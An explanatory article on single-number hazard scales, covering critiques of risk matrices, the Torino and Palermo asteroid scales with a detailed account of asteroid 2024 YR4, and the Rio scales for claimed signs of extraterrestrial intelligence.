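# Single-number hazard scales, from the Torino scale to AI risk levels

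## What a hazard scale does and how it can fail

A hazard scale uses numbers, letters or colours to show how serious a danger is. Specialists use such scales to share their judgement with people without the time or training to go through the evidence, such as ministers, journalists, emergency planners and families deciding whether to leave their homes. The Torino scale, for example, gives an asteroid a whole number from 0 to 10 based on its chance of hitting the Earth and the damage it would do. Similar scales exist for earthquakes, hurricanes, nuclear accidents and pandemics, and some AI companies now use numbered levels for their own systems.

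Similar-looking numbers can mean different things. A hazard rating is a number or level that shows how dangerous an event, object or situation is. A containment level specifies which safeguards must surround a dangerous thing, as biosafety levels do for laboratories that handle germs. A readiness level specifies how prepared an organisation must be, as DEFCON does for the US armed forces. A high number therefore need not mean high danger. For example, a laboratory with the strictest containment may threaten its neighbours less than a careless laboratory two levels lower.

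### What goes into the number

An official facing a danger would want to know at least four things: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be (severity is the amount of harm an event does or would do), how much time remains, and how confident the experts are in their estimates. A single number cannot convey all four, so each scale leaves some out, and the omission can matter even when the number is calculated correctly.

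Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing this year, which would kill 1,000 people downstream, and a dangerous stretch of road is certain to kill 10. Multiplying probability by deaths gives an expected toll of 10 for each, so a scale based on expected toll would put them at the same level, even though they call for very different responses. The road needs a crash barrier, and money spent there saves lives at a fairly predictable rate. The dam needs an inspection first, because engineers may find that the true chance of failure is close to zero or far above 1%. The operator can lower the water during the inspection. The villagers need a siren and a practised route uphill, even though there is a 99% chance that the dam won't fail this year. The local ambulance service would also be overwhelmed by a thousand deaths in one night, but not by ten spread over a year.

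A published hazard level also reflects somebody's attitude to loss, whether or not the designers wrote it down. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) starts from Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the outcome would be. Wall adds a fourth question, how the decision maker feels about the outcomes, and illustrates it with a simulation of the costs that earthquakes might cause over 20 years. A decision maker who begins to count costs as losses at 20 units finds the risk significant, while someone who begins at 28, with the same simulation and otherwise the same preferences, finds that it is not.

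Timing and confidence are the easiest details to lose when a scale reduces a hazard to a single number. A 1% chance of a flood tomorrow is a reason to move people, while the same chance in fifty years is a reason to build a levee. A 1% estimate based on a century of river records will probably still be about 1% next month, but one based on a hurried guess could easily be 10% or 0.01% by then. Someone who sees only the level cannot tell which kind of estimate it is based on.

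### Kinds of scale and kinds of rating

Most hazard scales are ordinal, meaning their levels are ranked but the steps between them are not equal or even known. Places in a race are also ordinal, since the runner who came second may have lost by a fraction of a second or by a minute. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, follows the psychologist S. S. Stevens in holding that adding or multiplying values on such a scale is meaningless, and complains that risk assessors routinely do both. One common method for analysing equipment failures ranks severity from 1 to 10 and multiplies that rank by other ranks to get a priority number, although an 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 4.

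On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the measured quantity by a fixed factor. If the factor is ten, level 6 is a hundred times level 4. Such scales can show a tremor and a catastrophe on one chart, but people read them badly. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic. A logarithmic scale can also look ordinal, as if its numbers only ranked the levels. The likelihood categories in Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of threats to the country, rise by a factor of five at each step, but the 2017 edition labelled its axes 1, 2, 3 and so on.

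Magnitude is the size of an event at its source, and intensity is its effect at a given place. A light bulb has one wattage, but how brightly it lights a page depends on how far away the page is. Similarly, a high-magnitude earthquake deep beneath an uninhabited region may harm nobody.

A scale saturates when events of different severity all get its highest rating. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms, for example, gives the same reading for everyone heavier than that. Some hazard scales have a fixed top level and saturate by design. Others have no upper limit, but the instruments or formulas behind them may still saturate.

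When a rating comes out and who issues it also matter. A provisional rating rests on early evidence, and its issuer expects to revise it. If it later falls, the public may conclude that the experts made a mistake, though better evidence often should lower a rating. A self-assigned rating comes from the body whose activity is being rated, as when a plant's operator rates an accident there. That body usually has the best information but also the strongest reason to prefer a low number.

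### Cox's critique of risk matrices

The usual way to turn likelihood and severity into one level is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a level, such as low, medium or high, and generally a colour from green to red. Road builders, counter-terrorism analysts and hospitals use risk matrices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which discusses the most capable AI systems, lists them among the common techniques for combining verbal ratings.

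Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) set out the critique that most later critics build on. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. Risks of very different sizes can share a level, which Cox calls range compression. The categories give no sound basis for dividing a safety budget. Users must also decide what counts as "severe" when the consequences are uncertain, so two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. Most surprisingly, a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

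Krisper repeats an example of this from Cox's work. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. On the grid in a US military safety standard, MIL-STD-882C, both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category. An ounce is a negligible spill, so the grid rates the first leak medium. Ten pounds is at least a marginal spill, so it rates the second high. But the first machine loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times what the second loses. The grid ranks them wrongly because it counts both once a week and 840 times a week as "frequent", and so ignores the difference in frequency that makes the first leak worse.

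A better top row would fix this example but not the general fault. If risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, hazards of equal risk lie along a curve that slopes down across the grid. The boundaries between cells are vertical or horizontal, so the curves must cut through cells. Near the boundary between two levels, some hazards on the higher side will always carry less risk than some on the lower side. Pickering and Cowley (2010), in *Risk Matrices*, point out that moving the grid lines or adding rows and columns does not remove the problem.

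Cox then worked out how much consistency a designer can still have, in a proof that the management blog Eight to Late, in *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), explains for non-specialists. Cox sets three requirements:

- Every red hazard must be a larger risk than every green one.
- A steady rise in likelihood and severity must pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red.
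- Equal risks must share a colour, at least at the red and green ends.

Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid meets the requirements. The cell where likelihood and severity are both highest is red, every cell where either is lowest is green, and the rest are yellow.

This result is awkward for anyone worried about rare catastrophes. If the categories are equally wide, the lowest row covers every likelihood up to one in three, so a 30% chance of the worst outcome on the chart would be green. To avoid this, designers may give every cell in the catastrophic column a high level, but then tiny risks are rated too high. Pickering and Cowley observe that many matrices rate the danger from a falling meteorite above "low", which implies that people should take preventive action against it.

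Risk matrices become less reliable when the severe hazards are also the rare ones, which is common, partly because safety work concentrates on making disasters infrequent. Cox calls a matrix in this situation "worse than useless". Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain why, using a four-cell grid and assuming that frequency falls by exactly as much as severity rises. Suppose the two always add up to 0.75 and each axis divides at 0.5. A hazard with frequency 0.15 and severity 0.6 has a risk of 0.09 and lands in a medium cell. A hazard with frequency 0.35 and severity 0.4 has a risk of 0.14 and lands in the low cell. Under these assumptions, every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one, so a coin toss would rank them better than the matrix does.

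Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether this happens with real hazards, using twelve infections that blood transfusion can transmit and mostly Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but the matrix still ranked the real infections correctly. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added four invented hazards to fill a gap in the data. Twelve infections are too few, and their severity scores too dependent on judgement, to show how often matrices mislead in practice, but the result suggests that the worst case is not typical. The real data did clearly show range compression, since the "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

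Defenders of matrices seldom dispute the mathematics. They usually reply that coarse levels are quick to use and easy to explain. Jensen, Bird and Nichols (2022), in *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, note that with categories, a safety team doesn't have to learn the underlying mathematics or spend hours working out an exact figure for each hazard. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) values the discussion that a matrix provokes, sometimes more than the rating itself. Many of these writers also want people to consider the colour when making a decision, but not to rely on it alone.

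This is a good defence of a matrix used in a meeting, where the people who chose the cell can explain their choice. It is a weaker defence of a published hazard scale, because the public sees the level but not the discussion. The levels are also less standard than they look. Jensen and colleagues describe a survey in which 99 English hospitals used the same five-by-five layout and cell numbering but had 28 different matrices, because they drew the colour bands differently.

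### Three tests for a hazard scale

A scale is informative if its levels separate situations that differ in ways that matter. Range compression and saturation are both failures to separate such situations. Adding levels can help, but *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* cautions that extra levels can reduce confidence in the final estimate when data are scarce.

A scale is actionable if a change of level changes what someone does. Pickering and Cowley describe organisations that choose the number of levels to fit the instructions they want to give, for instance to stop work at "high", carry on at "low" and take set precautions in between. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (EFSA is the European Food Safety Authority) recommends defining each level by what it implies for the assessment's conclusion. But people may start to care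 more about the boundary between levels than about the risk. In *Which risk should I fix?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that coloured cells biased people towards moving a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias.

A scale is hard to misread if lay readers draw the intended conclusion from it. Sutherland and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with a total of 2,699 people. In the first, members of the British public compared flood risks using either a standard matrix or a short paragraph of text. The matrix group got an average of 7.6 of 18 questions right and the text group 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. This gives little support to the claim that matrices are easy to explain. In the second experiment, some participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw the same levels numbered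 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level meant five times the one before. The first group scored 7.6 on average and the second scored 10.4.

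## The Torino and Palermo scales for asteroid impacts

Astronomers rate the danger from asteroids on two scales. The Torino scale has levels from 0 to 10 and is meant for the public. The Palermo scale is meant for specialists and gives a decimal number, usually negative. Unlike a Torino level, this number depends on how soon the impact would happen. The two scales sometimes rank two asteroids in opposite orders.

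### From a hazard index to the Torino scale

In the 1970s the geologist Eugene Shoemaker began searching the sky for the objects that make craters on the Earth and the Moon. Richard Binzel, an MIT planetary scientist who had been Shoemaker's summer intern in 1980, told Salon that such surveys eventually found objects with a small chance of hitting the Earth, such as 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 60,000. Astronomers had no agreed way to talk about these objects. Binzel thought that keeping quiet until further observations ruled out an impact would be wrong, and also unworkable because the observations were public and outsiders could calculate the orbits themselves.

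In 1995 Binzel presented a "hazard index" at a conference at the United Nations. It ran from 0 to 5, and by Binzel's account it produced a lot of discussion but little enthusiasm. In March 1998 the asteroid 1997 XF11 set off the kind of coverage that Binzel wanted to prevent, including a New York Post headline that read "Kiss your asteroid goodbye".

Binzel took advice from other astronomers and from science journalists, and drew up a new version that went up to 10. An International Astronomical Union workshop in Turin (Torino in Italian) adopted it in June 1999, and the union announced its endorsement on 22 July, according to MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters*. Binzel hoped people would learn to read the numbers as Californians read earthquake magnitudes. A Californian would shrug at a forecast of a magnitude 1 earthquake, but not at a magnitude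 6. Other designers later borrowed the idea to rate signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, and for a proposed scale of AI incidents.

### How an asteroid gets its level

An asteroid's level depends on its chance of hitting the Earth and on the energy of the impact, which follows from its mass and speed. Imagine a chart with energy along the bottom and probability up the side, on which each level has its own region. A new size estimate moves the asteroid left or right on the chart, and a better orbit usually moves it up or down. The levels come in five colours. In shortened form, the current descriptions from NASA are:

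| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | The chance of a collision is effectively zero, or the object is too small to do much damage |
| 1 | Green | A routine discovery; a collision is extremely unlikely |
| 2 | Yellow | A somewhat close pass; a collision is very unlikely |
| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction |
| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause regional devastation |
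| 5 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation |
| 6 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 7 | Orange | A very close encounter with a large object; an unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 8 | Red | A certain collision, with local destruction |
| 9 | Red | A certain collision, with regional devastation |
| 10 | Red | A certain collision, with a global climatic catastrophe |

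A higher Torino level does not always mean greater danger. A collision that is certain to happen and would wreck a small area is an 8, while a large asteroid with a 90% chance of causing a global catastrophe is at most a 7, because levels 8 to 10 require certainty. Cox found the same kind of reversal in risk matrices. The scale also doesn't distinguish between the worst impacts, since every certain impact with global effects is a 10, whether it would threaten civilisation or wipe out most life on Earth.

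Level 0 can be misleading too. The scale assigns 0 to every impact below one megaton, the energy of a million tons of TNT, even when the impact is certain. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 released about half a megaton, so it would have been rated 0 even if astronomers had predicted it years ahead. The explosion damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people.

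The Torino scale does not take time to impact into account. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, point out that similar asteroids get the same level whether they would arrive in 90 days or 90 years. They accept this because it keeps the scale simple enough for a wide public, and note that Binzel had stressed that readers also need the date. Leaving time out also prevents the level from rising as the date approaches even if astronomers have learned nothing new.

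The descriptions of some Torino levels take into account the date of the encounter, which the number itself leaves out. At levels 3 and 4, the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away. Governments may need contingency plans at level 5 if it is less than a decade away, and at level 6 if it is less than three decades away. An official therefore needs both the level and the date to know what to do.

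### The rewording of 2005

The original descriptions labeled levels 2 to 4 "meriting concern". The Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming* reported that even this modest wording had at times alarmed the public more than astronomers expected. Some critics said the scale was scaring people, and Binzel agreed that this was "the opposite of what was intended".

Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's near-Earth object programme, said in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that the programme lost credibility when the public saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next. A Torino level was provisional, but people took its withdrawal as the correction of a mistake.

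A working group of the International Astronomical Union consulted astronomers around the world for nearly a year and rewrote the descriptions of the Torino scale's levels, but did not change the calculation. The group described levels 2 to 4 as meriting "attention by astronomers" and added to the text for levels 1 to 4 that new observations will probably bring the level down to 0.

The new wording of the Torino scale appeared in a book chapter in autumn 2004, before the asteroid Apophis reached level 4 that December, so that rating did not prompt the change. MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* announced the new wording in April 2005.

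Some people thought better wording was not enough. *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* mentions critics who found the scale too complex and thought asteroid risks too remote and variable to reduce to simple numbers and colours. Fixing the first problem would require a simpler scale, but fixing the second would require a more detailed one, or none at all. Astronomers dealt with part of this conflict by using a separate scale among themselves.

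### The Palermo formula

By 2001 astronomers were finding possible impacts so often that they needed a way to decide which ones deserved telescope time. The Torino scale was little help because it put almost all of them at 0 or 1, so Chesley and colleagues proposed a second scale. They named it after Palermo, where the first asteroid was discovered at an observatory and where they had presented the scale at a conference.

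The Palermo scale compares the risk from one asteroid with the ordinary risk from all the others:

PS = log10[P / (f × T)]

Here P is the probability of the impact and T is the number of years until it would happen. The background frequency f is the average number of impacts per year with at least the same energy. If the energy is E megatons, then:

f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8) per year

By this formula, an impact of at least 1 megaton happens about every 33 years, one of at least 10 megatons about every 210 years, and one of at least 1,000 megatons about every 8,400 years. Multiplying f by T gives roughly the chance that some random object will cause an impact at least that large before the date in question.

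A Palermo value of 0 means the asteroid is just as likely to hit as such a random object. A value of −2 means it is 1% as likely, and +1 means it is ten times as likely. Because the scale is logarithmic, halving the remaining time raises the value by only 0.3 if the probability stays the same.

Chesley and colleagues use Eros to illustrate how the time until an impact affects its Palermo value. This large asteroid has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth around a million years from now. Multiplying that chance by the energy of the impact gives an expected energy of 160 megatons, more than for any other asteroid in their paper. The Palermo value is only −3.9, because the Earth can expect many other impacts over a million years. They remark that the event may seriously concern future inhabitants of the Earth, but not us.

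Specialists also prefer the Palermo scale because it has no steps, so two nearly identical asteroids can't end up on different sides of a boundary. It also separates objects that are all 0 on the Torino scale. The European Space Agency (ESA) had 2,221 objects on its risk list, according to its *Newsletter December 2026* (2026), which describes one with a Palermo value of −3.5 as having a "moderately high" rating. That value means about one three-thousandth of the background risk. Torino levels above 0 usually begin at a Palermo value of around −2.

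Astronomers can also add up the risks from several possible impacts by the same asteroid. The observations available in early March 1998 allowed at least eight impacts by asteroid 1997 XF11 between 2039 and 2048. The most serious had a Palermo value of −0.45, and their combined value was −0.34, a little under half the background risk. Archival images later ruled out these impacts.

A Palermo value does not measure how bad the impact would be. An object that could flatten a forest and one that could end civilisation can both have a value of 0, if each is as likely to hit as the background risk for its size. Chesley and colleagues therefore also report the expected energy, which is the impact probability multiplied by the impact energy. They did not intend the scale for the public, but they thought any value above 0 should come to public attention.

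### 2024 YR4 on both scales

The NASA-funded asteroid survey ATLAS discovered 2024 YR4 with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid passed the Earth. Its orbit takes almost exactly four years, so it would return in 2028 and 2032. Monitoring systems soon calculated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, describes what happened next.

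NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, which runs the Sentry monitoring system, raised the asteroid to Torino level 1 on 29 December. About two or three asteroids a year reach this level, and most soon drop back to 0, but this one's impact probability kept climbing through January and passed 1% on the 27th. Astronomers put its diameter at 40 to 90 metres, so it was probably large enough for level 3. It went straight from 1 to 3 because the regions for those levels border each other for an object of that size. Chesley and colleagues had complained in 2002 that neighbouring regions on the Torino chart do not always have consecutive numbers.

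The impact probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. It fell below 1% two days later and to 0.004% by 24 February, and the Torino level returned to 0. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to observations in the second half of February, mostly from some of the world's largest telescopes. By then the asteroid was too faint for most others.

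The Palermo value at the peak takes four steps to work out:

- **Energy.** NASA's centre gave an impact speed of 17 kilometres per second, and *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) assumes a mass of 290 million kilograms. Half the mass times the speed squared is 4.2 × 10^16 joules, or about 10 megatons.
- **Background frequency.** 0.03 × 10^(−0.8) is 0.00475 impacts per year.
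- **Background risk.** From 18 February 2025 to 22 December 2032 is 7.84 years, and 0.00475 × 7.84 is 0.0373.
- **Palermo value.** The logarithm of 0.031 / 0.0373, or 0.83, is −0.08.

So even at its peak, 2024 YR4 was slightly less likely to hit the Earth than a random object of at least the same energy over the same period. The same method gives a Palermo value of −0.40 for 31 January, when the impact probability was about 1.5%, which is close to the −0.43 in ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025).

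The peak value was not known to two decimal places, because the asteroid's size was uncertain. With the same density and speed, an asteroid 40 metres across would have had a peak value of about −0.5, and one 90 metres across about +0.3. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope later narrowed the diameter to 60 ± 7 metres, and *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives 60.8 metres.

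The background frequency is a bigger source of doubt. The formula uses a 1994 estimate, based largely on counts of craters on the Moon, which implies an impact like this about every 210 years. But Farnocchia's slides, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, put the average interval for an object of this size at about 5,000 years. With that figure, the peak Palermo value would have been about +1.3, or 20 times the background risk. Binzel's rough figure of one chance in a thousand per year would make it +0.6. A fixed formula makes values from different years comparable, which matters for ranking asteroids, but it is a poor basis for telling the public that an asteroid is no more dangerous than the background.

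### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

News outlets often asked why the impact probability kept changing. For an asteroid that will miss, this probability often rises for weeks and then suddenly falls to almost zero.

Astronomers don't know exactly where the asteroid will pass on 22 December 2032, so they mark all the places where it might cross an imaginary flat sheet at the Earth's position. The Earth is a disc on this sheet, about 13,000 kilometres across. The marked places form a long, thin strip that runs across the Earth and far out on both sides.

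Suppose the strip is 1.3 million kilometres long and every point along it is equally likely. The Earth covers 1% of its length, so the chance of an impact is 1%. New observations then shorten the strip to 430,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still inside, it covers 3% of the strip, and the probability has tripled even though the asteroid has not changed course. The probability rises because astronomers have ruled out many of the paths that would have missed.

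The next observations shorten the strip again. If the Earth is now outside it, the probability of impact drops to almost zero. If the Earth is still inside, the probability keeps rising, and for an asteroid that is going to hit, it eventually reaches 100%.

The rise is informative, because an asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting is three times as worrying as one with a 1% chance, but it is not a trend that should be expected to continue. Astronomers can even think a rise likely without having any reason to raise their estimate in advance, because the many cases in which the probability falls to zero balance the few in which it climbs towards certainty. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia, who calculated the orbit for NASA, estimated a 70% chance that the probability would pass 1%. The simulations in Farnocchia's slides a few weeks later included a worst case above 20%, but the most likely outcome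 was a fall below 0.1%.

### The comparison with Apophis

Before 2024 YR4, only two asteroids had been rated above level 1 on the Torino scale. *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper about a search for the asteroid in old images, notes that 2004 VD17 spent three months at level 2 in 2006, and that Apophis was at level 4 during one week in December 2004. Apophis still has the highest rating ever given on both the Torino and Palermo scales.

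Apophis is several hundred metres across, and astronomers at one point gave it a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth on 13 April 2029. Within days, they found it in images that the Spacewatch survey had taken three months before its discovery. The older positions let them trace a much longer stretch of its orbit and rule out the 2029 impact. Astronomers also looked for older images of 2024 YR4. Micheli and colleagues describe searches of archives going back to 1998, including images from 2016, when the asteroid had been bright enough for large telescopes to see. Astronomers found nothing usable from its earlier visits, so the alert lasted for weeks.

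ESA's newsletter of February 2025 lists the asteroids with the highest Palermo values. These are five of them:

| Asteroid | Palermo value | Torino level | Possible impact | Date of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apophis | +1.07 | 4 | April 2029 | December 2004 |
| 2002 NT7 | +0.18 | 1 | February 2019 | July 2002 |
| 1950 DA | +0.17 | None | March 2880 | April 2002 |
| 2004 VD17 | −0.23 | 2 | May 2102 | April 2006 |
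| 2024 YR4 | −0.43 | 3 | December 2032 | January 2025 |

At their peaks, Apophis and 2024 YR4 were about equally likely to hit Earth and only one level apart on the Torino scale. The possible Apophis impact was three times as many years away, which lowers its Palermo value. But Apophis is so much larger that its risk was still almost 12 times the background risk, while the risk from 2024 YR4 stayed just below the background.

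The two scales rank 2002 NT7 and 2024 YR4 in opposite order. 2002 NT7 was above the background risk on the Palermo scale but reached only Torino level 1, whereas 2024 YR4 was below the background risk and reached level 3. ESA attributes the lower Palermo rank of 2024 YR4 mostly to its small size. Torino level 3 requires an impact probability of at least 1%, while the Palermo scale can give a high value to a much less likely impact if the object is large enough. 1950 DA has no Torino level because the Torino scale covers only the next 100 years.

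### Three separate calculations

The three main systems that look for future impacts are NASA's Sentry, ESA's Aegis, and NEODyS, which is run by a group in Italy. Each calculates orbits and probabilities with its own methods. When a Palermo value is above −2, the three teams alert each other and check the result before publishing it. The first results for 2024 YR4 were above −2.

The three probabilities were within 20% of each other but fell on both sides of a Torino boundary, so ESA and NEODyS had the asteroid at level 1 while NASA had it at level 0. Two days later NASA raised it to level 1. By around 21 January the gap between the probabilities was larger, with NASA at 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and ESA at 0.99%. A small further rise would have put ESA at level 3 and left NASA at level 1.

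The teams met on 22 and 23 January to find out why. They compared how they weighted each observation, which ones they rejected as errors, and how they handled mistakes in timing. Some observatories had not reported error margins, and others had used outdated star catalogues. According to Farnocchia, the teams agreed that small differences were acceptable but that all three estimates should cross 1% at the same time, which they did on 27 January.

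This kept the official bodies from publicly disagreeing by two levels for a day. It also made their agreement weaker evidence than it looked, because the teams had just spent several days bringing their results closer together. They still used their own methods, and their results still differed. On 18 February NASA put the impact probability at 3.1%, ESA at 2.8% and NEODyS at 2.3%. With the inputs used above, these give Palermo values of −0.08, −0.12 and −0.21. All three meant Torino level 3, so in this case the coarser scale hid a difference the public didn't need to follow.

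The three teams' calculations are not fully independent, because they all use observations from the same clearing house, the Minor Planet Center, and a bad observation could cause errors in all of them. Having separate teams protects better against faulty software, questionable assumptions and breakdowns. On 8 January, wildfires forced NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California to close, and its servers shut down. Farnocchia kept working from home in Idaho, and the European teams were still operating.

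### What the levels set in motion

The formal response depended on probability and size rather than on the Torino level. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a NASA-coordinated group of observatories and space agencies, must issue a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. It issued its first warning outside an exercise on 29 January 2025, and a United Nations office passed it to member states the next day. NASA also notified other US agencies, including those responsible for emergencies and defence.

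A separate group of space agencies advises on missions to deflect asteroids. Under its guidelines, planning should begin when an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years. 2024 YR4 probably met these conditions, but on 5 February the group decided that specific recommendations were premature and preferred to wait until April or May, when the asteroid would fade from view. Borzych notes that in exercises such planning had usually begun at Torino level 1, and that this turned out to be too early in practice.

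Level 1 came too late for some astronomers, though. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance very precisely, but only when the asteroid is close. The Goldstone radar in California could have observed 2024 YR4 until about 29 December, the day NASA raised it to level 1. Its operators were away for the holidays and didn't know about the asteroid. If they had been told by 28 December, they would probably have detected it, and it might never have reached level 1. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could have reduced the uncertainty by 2 January to the level that optical telescopes didn't reach until May.

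An infrared telescope in Hawaii missed its chance in the same way. NASA has since tested automatic alerts with an asteroid called 2025 FA22, which reached Torino level 1 in April 2025. Earlier alerts would mean more false alarms, but the observers are specialists who can cope with them.

### What NASA's review found about public communication

Borzych, who interviewed 36 specialists and went through some 900 emails, calls the episode "generally a public relations success". NASA and ESA published accurate figures quickly, and most news stories reported a small but real chance of an impact. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of an impact means a 99% chance of a miss. NASA said little at first because it expected the probability to fall and did not want to dramatise the event. ESA published more and sooner, so a few outlets wrongly assumed NASA was not involved.

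In the worst distortion, a newspaper redrew an amateur's map of the band of the Earth's surface where the asteroid might land. The original was fairly accurate when it was published, but the newspaper's band crossed several countries that the original had not, and some smaller papers copied the mistake. NASA had asked other organisations not to publish such maps, partly because they leave out the much larger range of possible paths that miss the Earth.

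The review also found delays inside NASA, where senior managers had to approve online statements even if the underlying data were already public. The orbit specialists suggested that NASA approve some basic facts in advance, such as the probability, the rough size, the Torino level and the date of the close approach. A page listing these facts would always show the Torino level with the date, which readers need to interpret the level properly.

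These findings deserve some caution because the NASA office that had coordinated the response was, in effect, rating itself. Two of its leaders commissioned the review, and Borzych, an Air Force colonel, was on a fellowship there. The review also examined what newspapers printed, including 70 major articles, but did not test what readers understood.

Salon's interview with Binzel was careful, but it wrongly described 2024 YR4's odds of impact, then 1 in 43 (2.3%), as the highest ever recorded for an asteroid. Apophis had reached 2.7%, a record that 2024 YR4 broke a little later. In the same interview, Binzel said that anything below level 4 was no cause for worry. The official text for level 3 asks the public and officials to pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away, as this one was. People can pay attention without worrying, but readers who see only a yellow 3 may miss the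 distinction.

### The lunar impact

By the time the danger to the Earth had passed, astronomers had noticed that 2024 YR4 might hit the Moon. Webb's observations in the spring of 2025 raised the probability of a lunar impact to 3.8% and then to 4.3%, higher than it had ever been for the Earth. Neither scale rated this risk, because the Torino levels describe damage on the Earth and the Palermo formula uses the frequency of impacts on the Earth. Borzych reports that NASA's planetary defence office and the international warning network had no instructions to monitor lunar impacts. Yet such an impact could have thrown up debris that endangered satellites, as well as people on or near the Moon.

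The asteroid was too faint for ground-based telescopes to observe until 2028, but Webb observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the faintest detections of a near-Earth object so far. The observations reduced the uncertainty by a factor of 32.

To hit the Moon, the asteroid would have to pass between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometres from the Earth, measured along one line through the Earth. The earlier prediction was 269,000 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 23,000. On a bell curve, that puts about 4.2% of the possible paths in the impact range, close to the official 4.3%. If Webb's observations had only cut the standard deviation to 10,000 kilometres, without moving the prediction, the probability would have risen to about 6.5%. But the new prediction was 280,610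 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 720, which put the nearest edge of the impact range 28 standard deviations away.

NASA (2026) announced in March that the asteroid would pass about 21,200 kilometres above the Moon's surface. The observations behind that estimate also ruled out any Earth impact in the next hundred years, including one in 2047 that had remained possible but very unlikely.

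## The Rio, San Marino and Loeb scales for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence

Three scales modelled on the Torino scale deal with extraterrestrial intelligence, which nobody has ever observed. The Rio scale rates claims to have detected an extraterrestrial civilisation. The San Marino scale rates transmissions from Earth that such a civilisation might pick up. The Loeb scale rates objects that arrive from other star systems, mainly by how artificial they look.

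### The Rio scale

Iván Almár, a Hungarian astronomer, and Jill Tarter, who works on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), proposed the first of these scales in Rio de Janeiro in October 2000. A committee of the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA) adopted it in 2002. The IAA SETI Permanent Committee's *Rio Scale* compares the social effects of announcing such a discovery to those of announcing that a large asteroid is about to hit. The rating runs from 0 to 10 and is a product of two numbers:

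R = Q × δ

The Rio scale multiplies Q, the consequences if the claim is true, by δ, its credibility from 0 to 1, so a sensational claim that hardly anyone believes gets a low rating. In the original version, Q was a sum of points for the kind of signal, how astronomers found it and how far away it was. A message meant specifically for the Earth received six points for its kind, and stray radio leakage received two.

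By 2018 SETI researchers had largely stopped using the scale, and few journalists were familiar with it. *Rio 2.0* (Forgan, Wright and colleagues, 2018), a revision that Almár and Tarter co-wrote, adds that the scale tended to rate signals higher than most experts did. One likely reason is that the online calculator offered only five values for credibility: 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. A claim with one chance in a thousand of being true had to count as either impossible or 20% likely. Claims had also begun to reach the public before anyone had checked them, so the revisers wanted a score that a research team could work out in minutes and then update.

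### Rio 2.0 and its questionnaire

In the new version, three questions determine Q. The source's location adds between 0 points (outside our galaxy) and 4 (in the Solar System). Communication adds between 0 points (none) and 4 (two-way). Q also rises by 2 if the signal was intended for us and falls by 1 if the senders have apparently died out.

Credibility comes from three further scores, each with a maximum of 10. A is for whether the phenomenon really happened and can be studied again, B for whether the instrument produced it, and C for whether nature or human technology did. Then:

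J = A + B + C − 20

δ = 10^((J − 10)/2)

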